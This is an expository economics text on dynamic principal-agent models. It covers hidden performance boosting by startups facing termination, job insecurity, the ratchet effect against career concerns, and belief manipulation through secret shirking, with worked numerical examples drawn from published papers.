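The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ over a year. A bad startup attracts no lasting growth of its own, but at each moment it can choose any α between 0 and 1, for instance by paying for special promotions. At α = 1, its figures look just like a good startup's. This is performance boosting, a costly action that makes a bad type look good. It is hidden because the investor sees X but not α.

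The signal-to-noise ratio, ψ = μ/σ, measures how quickly the figures could expose a bad startup that did not boost. In the paper's main example ψ is 1.5, so if a good startup gains 150,000 subscribers a year on average, the noise has a standard deviation of 100,000 a year.

A bad startup earns u + c a year if it does not boost its performance and u if it boosts fully, so c is its concealment cost. After termination it earns nothing. In the example, u and c are both 1, which we can read as a million a year. The investor gets no direct benefit from performance. Compared with continuing forever, it gains 1 by terminating a bad startup and loses 1 by terminating a good one. Both sides discount the future at a rate of 0.5 a year.

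These payoffs are less artificial than they look, because Ekmekci and colleagues show that they can represent a relationship in which the startup's true worth eventually becomes known. Suppose funding costs the investor 0.5 million a year, and after 2.5 years on average the startup proves to be worth 2.5 million if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If the investor's own discount rate is 0.1, funding a good startup is worth 1 million to it today, and funding a bad one loses it 1 million. The discount rate of 0.5 is the sum of this 0.1 and the yearly rate of 0.4 at which the truth emerges.

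The investor can stop only at certain moments, which arrive at random at a rate λ (2 a year in the example). These might be board meetings or offers to buy the investor's shares.

### How the investor updates its belief

Let p be the investor's current belief that the startup is bad, and let a be the amount of boosting it expects from a bad startup. It then expects X to grow at the rate μ(1 − p + p·a). Its belief changes according to the difference between actual and expected growth:

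change in p = −ψ·(1 − a)·p(1 − p)·(actual change in X − expected change)/σ.

The investor lowers p when figures are better than expected and raises it when they are worse. The change is largest when the investor is most uncertain, which is when p(1 − p) is largest. The factor 1 − a captures suspicion, because the more boosting the investor expects, the less it learns from a good figure.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the investor expects no boosting. The investor then expects about 6,250 new subscribers this month, and if the startup gains 10,000 more than that, p falls to about 0.46. If the investor instead expects a bad startup to boost at an intensity of 0.64, it expects 10,250 new subscribers, and a gain of 10,000 more than that lowers p only to about 0.49.

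The startup can depart from the expected boosting without the investor noticing. Its choice of α changes the figures, but the investor still interprets them using a. In equilibrium the investor's expectation must be right, so α must equal a.

### Why the bad type never imitates fully

In equilibrium, a bad startup never boosts fully, whatever the investor's belief about its type, so the figures always contain some information. If the investor expected full boosting, it would expect good and bad startups to produce the same figures on average, so it would learn nothing from them and leave its belief unchanged. A bad startup would then have no reason to pay for boosting and would stop, making the investor's expectation wrong.

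If the investor expected no boosting, it would take the figures at face value, and a startup that cared enough about the future would want to boost. The equilibrium lies between these extremes because, as in the two-year model of Freixas and colleagues, an agent gains less by imitating when the principal expects more imitation.

The balance can be written in one line. Measure the belief by the log-odds that the startup is bad, log(p/(1 − p)), and let L be the loss in the bad startup's future earnings when the log-odds rise by one. Boosting fully lowers the log-odds at a rate of ψ²(1 − a) a year. One ψ appears because boosting moves the figures by that much relative to the noise, and the other because the investor gives cleaner figures more weight. Boosting is thus worth ψ²(1 − a)·L a year and costs c. A bad startup is willing to boost partially only when the two are equal, which requires

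a = 1 − c/(ψ²·L).

If ψ²·L is below c, the startup does not boost. In the example, ψ² is 2.25, so it boosts only when L exceeds 0.44. At the belief where the startup has the most at stake, L is about 2.67 and the boosting intensity is 0.83.

### The cutoff and the rise and fall of boosting

Ekmekci and colleagues look for equilibria in which both sides' behaviour depends only on the current belief and varies smoothly enough with it. They prove that exactly one exists (Theorem 1). In this equilibrium, the investor ends the relationship at the next opportunity if the belief is above a cutoff p*, and continues if it is below.

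In the example, the investor would break even by stopping at a belief of 0.5, but it waits until 0.565 because stopping is irreversible and better information may still arrive. It doesn't wait for near-certainty, since waiting delays the gain from dropping a bad startup. Even if the investor expected to learn the truth very quickly, it would stop at any belief above 0.9.

A bad startup never boosts if it is impatient enough, meaning that its discount rate is at or above a critical value r*. Ekmekci and colleagues give an equation for r*, which is about 1.47 in the example. At that rate, a million received a year from now is worth about 0.23 million today, so only a very impatient startup would refrain from boosting. If chances to stop came only once every two years on average, r* would fall to about 0.64. It also falls if the figures are noisier or boosting is more expensive, because boosting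 then achieves less relative to its cost. The investor's patience and payoffs do not affect r*.

The startup in the example has a discount rate of 0.5, so it boosts performance, but only at intermediate beliefs. The table shows its behaviour, calculated from the paper's solution. The third column averages over good and bad startups at each belief.

| Belief that the startup is bad | Boosting intensity of a bad startup | Expected growth, as a share of μ | Bad startup's expected future earnings, in millions |
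|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 90% | 2.97 |
| 0.195, where boosting starts | 0 | 81% | 2.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 76% | 2.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 82% | 1.71 |
| 0.565, the cutoff | 0.83 | 91% | 1.26 |
| 0.633, where boosting ends | 0 | 37% | 1.01 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 0.84 |

A bad startup with a very good reputation spends little on boosting its performance. The investor would need to see a long run of poor figures before considering whether to stop funding it, so a slightly better reputation adds little to the startup's future earnings. As the investor's belief that the startup is good falls toward the cutoff for stopping, each disappointing month puts more of those earnings at risk, and the startup boosts harder. Ekmekci and colleagues call this the "scramble-to-rescue" effect.

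Boosting peaks exactly at the cutoff because the investor's decision changes there. If the investor gave the figures much weight there, a bad startup would strictly prefer to boost fully, which cannot happen in equilibrium. The investor must therefore expect so much boosting that a good figure carries only about a sixth of its usual weight.

Beyond the cutoff, a bad startup still boosts its performance, because the investor's next chance to end the relationship is half a year away on average and the startup's reputation may recover first. It boosts less and less as recovery becomes less likely, and stops at 0.633. It then collects its 2 million a year until the investor ends the relationship. If the investor could act almost at once, this last phase would nearly vanish, and boosting would drop abruptly at the cutoff.

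### Good figures shortly before the end

The investor sees performance but not boosting, so the model's observable prediction is about expected growth, μ(1 − p + p·a). A higher p means that more of the startups still funded are bad, which lowers expected growth, but near the cutoff bad startups also boost harder, which raises it. In the example, expected growth falls from 81 to 76 per cent of μ as p rises from 0.195 to 0.35, then climbs to 91 per cent at the cutoff. Without boosting, only a startup with a 9 per cent chance of being bad would have expected growth that high, so a startup about to lose its funding can perform as well on average as one that the investor trusts.

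By Theorem 2, expected growth follows this pattern whenever there is any boosting, provided that chances to stop come often enough. If they are rare, growth may simply decline as the belief worsens, although the pattern returns if the startup is patient enough. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2022) also make the prediction for the hidden action, writing that a spike in "manipulation intensity" and expected performance often precedes termination.

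The investor isn't fooled on average, and it grows more suspicious only when the figures fall short of what it expected. A startup that reaches the cutoff has therefore disappointed the investor along the way, even though the investor's expectations were rising. The predicted spike is an average across many startups with the same reputation, and a particular startup's figures may well be poor. The spike also ends before the final day, because the investor stops only once its belief is above the cutoff, where expected growth is already falling. In the example, the investor may have to wait months for an opportunity to stop.

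Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may help explain three well-known corporate failures. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, reported that it had sold 470 per cent more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. Its share price fell by 75 per cent in April 2020, after it was suspected of fabricating sales data and then admitted it. Theranos, a blood-testing company, claimed annual revenues of $100 million in 2014, but its true revenues were $100,000. WeWork, which rents out office space, had expanded to more than 86 cities despite growing doubts about its profits. It delayed its stock-market listing in September 2019 and then lost 90 per cent of its valuation.

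Luckin fits the model best because it secretly inflated a performance measure while suspicion grew. But a single quarter's growth rate does not show that performance surged as the crash approached. Luckin's admission of fraud also revealed the truth at once, while the model's investor becomes more doubtful gradually. The Theranos example has only one false figure, with no earlier one to compare it to. WeWork's expansion was real and public. Its investors also had to pay for it, while the model assumes that performance matters to the investor only as information.

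All three companies are also on the list because they failed spectacularly after impressive reports. Testing the prediction would require a larger group of startups, including those that declined quietly and those whose good figures were genuine, and a measure of what investors believed at the time. Ekmekci and colleagues claim only that the cases seem consistent with their model. The cases show that strong figures and growing suspicion can occur together, but this would also happen if some companies simply lied until someone caught them.

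### A worker who slows learning in the open

An agent can keep a principal from learning without hiding anything. *Job Insecurity* (Kuvalekar and Lipnowski, 2020) analyses a firm and a worker who may or may not suit each other. As in models of career concerns, neither knows at the start whether the match is good, and both learn from the worker's output. The worker earns a fixed wage and wants only to stay employed. At each moment the worker chooses an action that the firm can see and that is no burden to the worker. A higher action produces more if the match is good and makes output a clearer sign of whether it is.

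Kuvalekar and Lipnowski prove that the firm earns no more than it would if the worker always chose the lowest action, even though doing what the firm wants would not in itself make the worker worse off. A worker whose job is safe for now has nothing to gain from new information, because good news does not raise the wage and bad news may lead to dismissal. The worker therefore prefers the action that reveals least, which is also the least productive one.

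A constructed example shows how this varies with the worker's standing. The firm pays 0.5 per unit of time to employ the worker. A well-matched worker produces as much as the action chosen, which can be anything from 1 to 2, and a badly matched one produces nothing on average. The discount rate and the noise are both 1, and m is the probability that the match is good.

- If m is above 1/3, the firm keeps the worker for certain and the worker chooses 1. Just above 1/3, the firm expects to lose 0.17 per unit of time, but it waits because the match may turn out to be good. At m = 0.9, it expects to earn 0.40.
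- If m is between 1/4 and 1/3, the firm dismisses the worker at random times. The worker chooses an action between 1.5 and 2, just high enough for the firm to break even.
- If m is below 1/4, the firm dismisses the worker at once.

Random dismissal is necessary in the middle range. If the firm dismissed everyone below 1/3 immediately, a worker still employed there would have nothing to lose and would choose 2, hoping for a burst of good news. At that level he would be worth keeping, so immediate dismissal would not be the firm's best choice.

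The worker is therefore least productive when his job is moderately secure, because less secure workers choose higher actions and more secure ones are more likely to be well matched. Kuvalekar and Lipnowski cite one study that seems to find this U-shape, some that link insecurity to higher productivity, and others that link it to lower productivity. They also note that workers' effort tends to fall when a probationary period ends. Their model predicts this, but so would any theory in which the threat of dismissal makes people work harder. The worker is cautious partly because he gains little from success. If a good enough record led to a better-paid position, a worker close to promotion would choose the highest action to get there sooner.

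In both models, performance dips at an intermediate reputation and recovers as dismissal approaches. The bad startup's extra growth near the cutoff makes the figures less informative and doesn't directly benefit the investor, whereas the insecure worker's extra output is real and helps the firm learn faster.

### Ratchet effect or reputation building

Unlike the strong factories and firms of the earlier models, the bad startup performs too well, and good results only let it survive longer on the same terms. When both sides are very patient, the investor learns nothing useful. Ekmekci and colleagues still call this result a strong form of the ratchet effect, because the investor cannot promise not to use what it learns against the startup.

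Defining the ratchet effect by the principal's inability to promise to ignore what it learns supports counting boosting as an example. A bad startup would not boost its figures if it knew that the investor would ignore them. Boosting also resembles the pooling that Laffont and Tirole found, since one type gives something up to look like another and the principal learns less as a result.

Reputation building would also be a reasonable name for it. Ekmekci and colleagues call the probability that the startup is good its reputation, and "Reputation" is the published article's only keyword. Their good startup is a commitment type in the language of reputation theory, meaning a type that always behaves the same way and that others can imitate. Cetemen and Margaria (2024), in *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options*, place the model at the intersection of research on reputation and signalling.

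Whether the good type can respond also affects the results. Ekmekci and colleagues find that if a good startup can choose its growth at no cost, their equilibrium still exists, but so do others, including one in which neither type grows and the investor ignores the growth figures. Cetemen and Margaria let both types respond. In one of their applications, an employer wants to promote only capable workers, but every worker wants promotion, so both types work harder than they otherwise would. This can make performance more informative, because capable workers also try to stand out. The employer then sets a stricter standard for promotion. A sufficiently patient worker who did not yet know his own ability would be better off if he could commit to ignoring the prospect of promotion.

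Boosting differs most clearly from the classic ratchet in whether the principal would gain by promising to ignore what it learns. Laffont and Tirole's regulator would gain, but the investor would lose. It would have to decide on its initial belief alone, and Ekmekci and colleagues show that its equilibrium payoff is always higher than the payoff from doing so. In the example, an investor that starts with a belief of 0.5 and ignores the figures has an expected payoff of zero, so it does better by using them, even though boosting makes them less useful.

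Kuvalekar and Lipnowski's firm may be closer to the regulator in this respect. If the firm promised to keep the worker whatever happened, he would have no reason to avoid the highest action. In the constructed example with m = 0.5, a job for life would raise the firm's expected profit from 0.06 to 0.50, even though the firm could never dismiss an unsuitable worker. With a smaller difference between the highest and lowest actions, the firm would do better to keep its right to dismiss.

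Which promises could help also depends on whether the agent is holding back its performance or boosting it. A promise not to demand more after good results encourages a strong factory, but it would not help a bad startup, which fears how the investor will respond to poor figures. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that the investor might instead commit to a grace period or a deadline, though they leave the design of the best contract open.

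## How much a principal learns from boosted performance

An investor who watches a startup's boosted figures does better than one who ignores them, but worse than one who knows the startup's type. Ekmekci and colleagues use these two benchmarks to measure how much the figures help the investor.

Without any information, the investor has only its initial belief p that the startup is bad. In the example, stopping gains it 1 million if the startup is bad and loses it 1 million if the startup is good, which averages 2p − 1. It therefore stops at the first opportunity if p is above 0.5 and otherwise continues for ever. Opportunities come twice a year on average. At a discount rate of 0.5, the wait reduces the value of stopping to 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8, of what it would be today. This gives

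no-information payoff = 0.8·max(0, 2p − 1).

An investor who learns the type at once stops only bad startups, so

full-information payoff = 0.8·p.

The equilibrium payoff is easiest to find at the cutoff of 0.565. The investor is indifferent there between waiting and stopping immediately, so the equilibrium payoff equals the payoff from stopping, 2 × 0.565 − 1 = 0.13. The table compares this with the benchmarks and with the payoff if bad startups could not boost.

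| What the investor can use, at a belief of 0.565 | Payoff, in millions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Figures that a bad startup can boost | 0.13 |
| The same figures without boosting | 0.25 |
| The startup's true type | 0.45 |

Honest figures would add about 0.15 million to the no-information payoff. Boosting destroys more than four fifths of that gain.

### Why more precise figures can be less informative

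Making the figures more precise, an obvious remedy, has two opposing effects on how much the investor learns. If startups had to disclose more about market conditions, for instance, investors could more easily tell lasting growth from luck, which in the model means a higher signal-to-noise ratio ψ. But bad startups also boost harder when the figures are more precise. The investor's belief moves in proportion to ψ·(1 − a), where a is the boosting it expects from a bad startup, so the higher ψ makes the belief move more and the extra boosting makes it move less. The next table shows both effects at the cutoff, calculated from the paper's solution with the rest of the example unchanged.

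| Yearly noise, in subscribers | ψ | Boosting intensity a | Effective precision ψ·(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 150,000 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 75,000 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 0.996 | 0.01 |

A bad startup does not boost at all when the figures are very noisy, because boosting would barely change the investor's belief. Halving the noise from 100,000 subscribers to 50,000 makes the investor's belief at the cutoff less than a twentieth as responsive to the figures.

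To see why, rearrange the condition for partial boosting from the last section, where c is the yearly cost of full boosting and L measures how much a bad startup loses when its reputation worsens:

ψ·(1 − a) = c/(ψ·L).

Doubling ψ would halve the effective precision even if L stayed the same, and L also rises. When beliefs hardly move near the cutoff, a startup tends to stay on the same side of it, so a small difference in reputation decides whether it keeps its funding.

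By Theorem 3, the investor's payoff falls to the no-information payoff as chances to stop become more and more frequent (as ψ grows without limit). The investor's belief still changes, but not in a way that helps it. Suppose 70 of 100 startups are bad, and the figures expose 40 of the bad ones almost at once. Half of the remaining 60 are bad, so the investor's belief about them settles very close to 0.5, where it breaks even whether it stops or continues. Before discounting, the investor gains 40 million from stopping the exposed startups and nothing on average from the others. Stopping all 100 without looking at any figures would have gained the same 40 million, since the 70 bad ones would bring in 70 million and the 30 good ones would cost 30 million.

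If fewer than half of the startups are bad, the investor learns gradually, and more and more slowly as its belief approaches 0.5. The belief never crosses that level, so the investor always continues, as it would have with no information.

For any finite ψ, the payoff stays above the no-information level, so precise figures are never worse than no figures. They can be worse than noisier ones, though, and the best precision is usually intermediate. Ekmekci and colleagues infer that venture capitalists may do better when a startup operates in a volatile market, and that rules requiring very precise disclosure can hurt investors. This reasoning assumes that precision does not make boosting visible or change its cost. The theorem therefore does not cover a rule that forces startups to report their spending on promotions, because such a rule would reveal the boosting itself.

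### When slow decisions help

Very precise figures do help the investor if its chances to stop are rare. To see why, compare two extreme options for a bad startup. If it boosts fully and keeps its funding for ever, it earns u a year, which is worth u/r today, where r is its discount rate. If it never boosts, the investor recognises it almost immediately, but it goes on earning u + c a year until the investor's next chance to stop. With λ chances a year, that is worth (u + c)/(r + λ). The startup prefers not to boost if λ is below

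r·c/u.

This is the threshold in Theorem 3. In the example it equals 0.5, or one chance every two years. The formula in the 2021 working paper gives the same value, but a figure caption there gives 0.25 for the same parameters, so the exact number is worth checking in the published article.

Below the threshold, the investor learns the startup's type almost at once when the figures are very precise, and the investor's payoff approaches the full-information payoff as precision increases. With λ = 0.4, for example, a bad startup that the investor has recognised can expect to earn 2.22 million, more than the 2 million from boosting for ever. The startup's boosting intensity then stays below 0.78 however precise the figures are, so the figures always keep at least 22 per cent of their usual weight.

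An investor can therefore gain from having fewer chances to stop funding. Suppose the figures are extremely precise and the initial belief is 0.5. With two chances to stop a year, the investor's payoff is close to zero. With one chance every two and a half years, it is about 0.22 million, even though the investor must keep funding startups it knows are bad. The delay commits the investor to not ending the relationship too soon, which gives a bad startup less reason to boost.

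The loss from delay can outweigh this benefit if the investor is already fairly sure that the startup is bad. If the investor thinks there is a 90% chance that it is bad, they would get about 0.64 million with two chances a year and 0.40 million with one every two and a half years. A venture capital fund that expects most of its startups to fail quickly would probably not want its board to meet less often.

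### Patience on one side or both

A patient investor can wait longer for evidence, but a startup that is also patient has more to gain from keeping its funding. Which effect is stronger depends on how patient each side is.

Suppose first that the investor becomes extremely patient while the startup's discount rate stays at 0.5. The startup's boosting at the cutoff does not depend on the investor's discount rate, so its intensity never exceeds 0.83 and the figures always keep at least about a sixth of their weight. An investor who can wait long enough will learn the truth from them. The investor stops only when almost certain that the startup is bad, and its payoff approaches the full-information payoff.

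If the startup becomes extremely patient and the investor does not, the yearly cost of boosting becomes negligible compared with the value of staying funded. A bad startup then boosts almost fully at the cutoff and at all better reputations. The cutoff falls to the break-even belief of 0.5, and the investor gets no more than the no-information payoff.

In Theorem 4, both discount rates approach zero and their ratio approaches some positive number. The investor again gets the no-information payoff. This holds for any positive ratio, even if the investor's discount rate is always a hundredth of the startup's.

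Greater patience does not help the investor here, as a change of time scale shows. Suppose both discount rates are divided by 100, so that the parties care about the next century as they used to care about the next year. A century contains 200 chances to stop instead of two. Because noise partly averages out over the longer period, the signal-to-noise ratio is also ten times higher, at 15 instead of 1.5. Making both sides more patient is therefore equivalent to making the figures more precise and the chances to stop more frequent. By Theorem 3, the investor gains nothing from the figures under these conditions.

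In this patient limit, if the investor's belief starts below 0.5, a bad startup earns an average of 1 million a year, as if it boosted fully and kept its funding for ever. If the belief starts above 0.5, the startup loses its funding so early that it earns a negligible amount compared with what a long relationship would have paid. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, in the *Online Appendix for “Learning from Manipulable Signals”*, prove by contradiction that the investor will not delay ending the funding in this second case. If it did, its belief would have to stay near 0.5, since at any higher belief it would rather stop. A bad startup already boosts almost fully while the relationship lasts, so boosting fully all the time would cost it hardly any more and would make the investor's belief more likely to reach the levels at which the investor delays. The startup would therefore want to change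 its behaviour, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

### A one-shot game with the same outcome

*Reputation and Screening in a Noisy Environment with Irreversible Actions* (Ekmekci and Maestri, 2019) studies a wider class of relationships. In each period, the principal either waits or takes an irreversible action that ends the game. The agent is either one of several commitment types or a normal type, who chooses what to do. The principal may observe the agent's actions only with noise.

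In what they call contracting games, the agent wants to avoid the irreversible action, and the principal wants to take it against the normal type. The startup's situation is a contracting game, and so is the classic ratchet effect, where the irreversible action is imposing harsher terms. In screening games, by contrast, the agent wants the principal to take the action. For example, an unskilled worker on short-term contracts may hope for a permanent job, which the employer would like to give only to skilled workers.

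Ekmekci and Maestri prove that, as both sides become very patient, their payoffs in a long relationship with noisy evidence approach those of a one-shot signalling game without noise. In that game, the agent first chooses once and for all how to behave, possibly at random. The principal observes this choice, including the probabilities, and then either acts or waits for ever.

In a constructed example of a screening game, an employer has 100 workers, of whom 70 are unskilled. Giving a skilled worker a permanent job gains the employer 1, and giving one to an unskilled worker loses it 1. What the workers produce before then doesn't directly affect its payoff. At the start, 40 unskilled workers make no effort to look skilled, and they never get a permanent job. The other 30 imitate the 30 skilled workers. Half of those who look skilled really are, so the employer is indifferent about giving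 them permanent jobs. It does so after a wait that makes imitation just worthwhile for the unskilled. It gains 30 from the skilled workers and loses 30 on the imitators, so it nets zero, the same as if it had given nobody a permanent job.

The unskilled workers sort themselves at the start because gradual sorting would not benefit them. A worker who expects to be indifferent later between continuing to imitate and giving up gains nothing from the effort he has already made, so he would do better to give up at once. With noisy observation, the normal type never reveals himself completely, but almost all the information that affects payoffs still comes out early.

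*Wait or act now?* (Ekmekci and Maestri, 2022), the published version of this research, states that a patient agent reveals "virtually all information that influences the principal" at the beginning. This is consistent with Theorem 4, according to which a patient investor learns nothing useful, because information can influence a principal's decisions without raising its payoff. Ekmekci and Maestri also find that the principal does not benefit from what it learns. In the example, the employer learns early that 40 workers are unskilled, but it would not have given them permanent jobs anyway. What it learns about the other 60 changes its decision but leaves it no better off, because it is indifferent about employing them permanently. Likewise, an uninformed investor would have stopped the 40 startups that very precise figures exposed at once.

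Learning may also continue for a very long time without helping the principal. In contracting games where any signal can follow any action, the normal type cannot keep imitating forever, and a principal who acts after a delay is close to indifferent when it acts. Suppose an investor in such a game starts with 30 bad startups and 70 good ones. By Bayes' rule, it will eventually stop all the bad ones and also 30 of the good ones, because half of those it stops must be good. The investor's gains and losses from stopping cancel out, and for patient players the stopping happens so late that it barely affects today's payoffs.

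Ekmekci and Maestri also consider a principal who can end the game by promoting or demoting the agent. They find that screening is ineffective in that case too.

### Promising to use only part of the information

If the investor ignored the figures completely, it would get only the no-information payoff. A useful promise must therefore let the investor use some of what it learns, but less than it will want to use after seeing the figures.

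An invented one-shot example shows how such a promise can work. Of 100 agents, 40 are bad. Staying in the relationship is worth 10 to an agent, and being dismissed is worth 0. The principal recognises a bad agent unless that agent gives up 2 to look good. The principal gains 1 by dismissing a bad agent and loses 1 by dismissing a good one.

If the principal cannot promise to ignore what it learns, it dismisses every agent it recognises as bad. A bad agent therefore boosts its performance to look good, which leaves it with a net payoff of 8 instead of 0. All the agents then look alike, and since most are good, the principal keeps them all and gains nothing.

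Suppose the principal can instead promise to dismiss a recognised bad agent only with probability q. An agent who does not boost can then expect 10·(1 − q), compared with 8 from boosting. He has no reason to boost as long as

10·(1 − q) ≥ 8, or q ≤ 0.2.

At q = 0.2, bad agents are willing to reveal themselves by not boosting. The principal dismisses 8 of them on average, keeps every good agent and gains 8. If it tried to dismiss 30 per cent, bad agents could expect only 7 from not boosting, so they would all boost and the principal would gain nothing.

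The principal can dismiss bad agents without giving them a reason to boost only if the probability of dismissal is at most the cost of boosting divided by the value of staying. A fine that raised the expected cost of boosting from 2 to 5 would raise that limit to one half.

If most agents are bad, a different promise is better. Suppose 70 of the 100 are bad. With no information, the principal would dismiss everyone and gain 40. It gains the same amount in the one-shot game without a promise, since 40 bad agents reveal themselves and it breaks even on the rest. But if the principal can commit, it can promise to dismiss everyone who looks bad and 80 per cent of those who look good. A bad agent would then have to give up 2 for a one-in-five chance of keeping 10, so it would gain nothing on average by boosting. The principal dismisses all 70 bad agents and 24 good ones, for a gain of 46. In both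 versions of the example, looking good lowers the probability of dismissal by 20 percentage points, the most it can without making bad agents boost.

The same logic applies more widely to decisions based on data that people can manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) studies settings in which data become less informative when decisions depend more strongly on them. It shows that a decision maker should commit to underusing the data, because this reduces the loss of information and makes the decisions more accurate.

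The principal will be tempted to break such a promise. In the first version of the example, it has to keep 32 agents it knows are bad, and it would gain another 32 by dismissing them. Delay can have the same effect as a low probability of dismissal, because an agent who leaves late enough still collects 8 of the 10 it would get by staying. An investor that rarely has a chance to stop cannot break that promise even if it wants to.

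## When neither side knows the agent's ability or the job's difficulty

When a factory installs a new machine, neither the manager nor the operator may know how much it can produce. Both start with the same information and learn from the same output, so the operator, unlike the strong firms in the earlier models, has no private knowledge of the machine to hide. The ratchet effect still arises, because the manager cannot see how much effort the operator put in.

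### Ratchet effect or career concerns

Suppose output in each of two years is

y = q + e + noise,

where q is a lasting quality that neither side knows and e is the agent's hidden effort. The agent earns a fixed sum a plus a bonus b per unit of output, with subscripts for the year. Effort costs the agent e²/2, so it works until e equals what one more unit of output brings it.

After the first year, the principal compares output with what it expected, given the effort it assumes the agent made. It attributes part of any surprise to quality and the rest to luck. If both are normally distributed, one more unit of output raises its estimate of q by

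k = variance of q / (variance of q + variance of the noise).

If the agent secretly works harder and produces one extra unit, the estimate of q rises by k, although q itself has not changed. The effect on next year's pay depends on what q represents.

If q belongs to the job, such as the productivity of a new machine, the agent could earn no more elsewhere than before. The principal now expects the second-year bonus to pay out k·b₂ more, so it cuts the fixed sum by that amount. The agent never collects the extra bonus, because the machine is no better than it was. The first-year incentive is therefore

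b₁ − δ·k·b₂.

If q is an ability that other employers value equally, they bid for the agent until its expected pay equals its expected output. Expected output has risen by k, and the bonus will account for k·b₂ of that, so the fixed sum rises by k·(1 − b₂). The incentive becomes

b₁ + δ·k·(1 − b₂).

With both bonuses at 0.5, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the agent's effort is 0.275 in the first case and 0.725 in the second. The lower effort is a ratchet effect, and the higher effort reflects career concerns, which also motivate Holmström's managers. Those managers get no bonus, so their whole incentive is δ·k, or 0.45 here. In equilibrium, employers allow for this effort and judge ability correctly on average. The agent still has to keep up the effort, because employers would mistake lower output for lower ability.

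Bhaskar (2012), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation*, identifies the same difference from Holmström: the uncertainty concerns the job, or an ability useful only in that job, so the agent needs explicit incentives to work. Many cases lie in between. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, let the agent bargain for a share of the surplus. If h is the part of each extra unit of quality that goes to the agent, the implicit incentive, leaving out discounting, is

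k·(h − b₂).

Setting h = 0 gives the ratchet formula, and setting h = 1 gives the career formula. The two forces cancel when h = b₂.

A principal that understands the implicit incentive can adjust the first-year bonus to offset it, and loses nothing by doing so if the agent doesn't mind risk. The first-year figures below are for a risk-averse agent and come from Kaarbøe and Olsen's formulas. They assume that quality and noise each have a variance of 1, that the agent dislikes risk just enough to make 0.5 the best second-year bonus, that there is no discounting, and that pay and learning depend on the same measure.

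| Agent's part of an extra unit of quality, h | Best first-year bonus | Implicit incentive | Total incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ratchet effect) | 0.536 | −0.25 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 |
| 1 (career concerns) | 0.036 | +0.25 | 0.286 |

The total incentive is 0.286 in every row, below the 0.429 the principal would set in a single year. The principal sets it lower because each unit of unexpected first-year output changes the agent's two-year pay by 0.536, which is a lot of risk for an incentive of that size. In the last row, the bonus rises from almost nothing in the first year to 0.5 in the second. Gibbons and Murphy similarly found in 1992 that explicit incentives become more important over a career, as less remains to be learned.

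Anything the principal learns from creates implicit incentives, even if pay is not explicitly tied to it. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's example, a school pays no bonus for test results, but its teachers may still teach to the test because high scores suggest talent and lead to better salaries.

### Comparing one agent with another

A principal with several agents can judge each against the others. In a single period this helps, because a colleague's result shows how much of an agent's output was due to shared luck, such as a good season. Over a longer relationship, comparison also changes k. *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* (Meyer and Vickers, 1997) shows that this can strengthen or weaken the implicit incentives, depending on whether the agents are more alike in their luck or in their lasting qualities.

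Suppose two salespeople share a regional market, so their luck is similar but their abilities are unrelated. If only one has a good year, the market is probably not the reason, and that person's result is better evidence of ability. Comparing them therefore raises k. Now suppose two operators in different towns run the same model of machine. Each operator's output is also evidence about the other's machine, so the principal relies less on each operator's own output, and k falls.

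The next table applies this to the earlier example, with the bonuses unchanged and a correlation of 0.8 in whatever the two agents share.

| What the agents share | k | Incentive if quality belongs to the job | Incentive if quality is a marketable ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Luck | 0.60 | 0.232 | 0.768 |
| Quality | 0.40 | 0.318 | 0.682 |

Comparing agents' performance strengthens career concerns when the agents share the same luck, but it also worsens the ratchet effect in that case. It eases the ratchet effect when their jobs are alike. Because these effects may work against the gain from filtering out luck, Meyer and Vickers conclude that the total effect of comparison on efficiency is ambiguous.

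Workers whose machines share a quality also have a reason to police each other. In the last row, an extra unit from one operator raises the principal's estimate of the other's machine by 0.24, which lowers the other's fixed pay. Bhaskar cites workplace studies in which workers punished colleagues who broke a norm of low output, and sees this as limiting what comparison can achieve.

### How secret shirking pays off later

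When an agent secretly shirks, the principal blames a poor result on the difficulty of the job, while the agent knows that its own low effort was partly responsible. Economists call this belief manipulation.

This constructed example uses probabilities from *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018). A job is equally likely to be easy or hard. With effort, the agent succeeds with probability 0.75 if the job is easy and 0.5 if it is hard. Without effort, those probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.25. Effort reduces the agent's utility by 1 unit. Each contract binds for one year only, and an agent who makes the effort is no better off than if it had refused the contract.

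| First-year result | Principal's belief that the job is easy, expecting effort | Belief of an agent that shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 0.33 | 0.40 |

After either result, the agent is more optimistic than the principal by 1/15. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.25, so the second-year contract must make success worth 4 units more than failure. An agent that thinks the job is easier than the principal does earns a surplus from this contract equal to the difference in beliefs, or 0.067. To stop the agent from shirking in the first year, the principal must make effort worth 1.067 instead of 1, which requires a gap of 4.27 between success and failure.

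With other probabilities, shirking may leave the agent more pessimistic than the principal after some results. The agent then refuses the second-year contract and loses nothing. As Bhaskar explains in the 2012 paper, because the agent can decline the losses and keep the gains, it benefits from shirking if even one result leaves it more optimistic than the principal. Such a result always exists when the outcomes that suggest an easy job also suggest effort. The agent's beliefs must average out to the initial 0.5, while the principal's average only 0.43 because shirking makes success rarer than the principal expects.

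Career concerns work against this temptation. Suppose the agent could earn Λ more elsewhere if the uncertain quality were good, and outside employers share the principal's belief. Shirking then also lowers what the agent can earn elsewhere, and in the example the later gain from shirking is (1 − Λ)/15. At Λ = 1 the agent has no dynamic reason to shirk, and above that it has an extra reason to work. Bhaskar and Mailath's results apply when Λ is small enough for the ratchet effect to outweigh career concerns.

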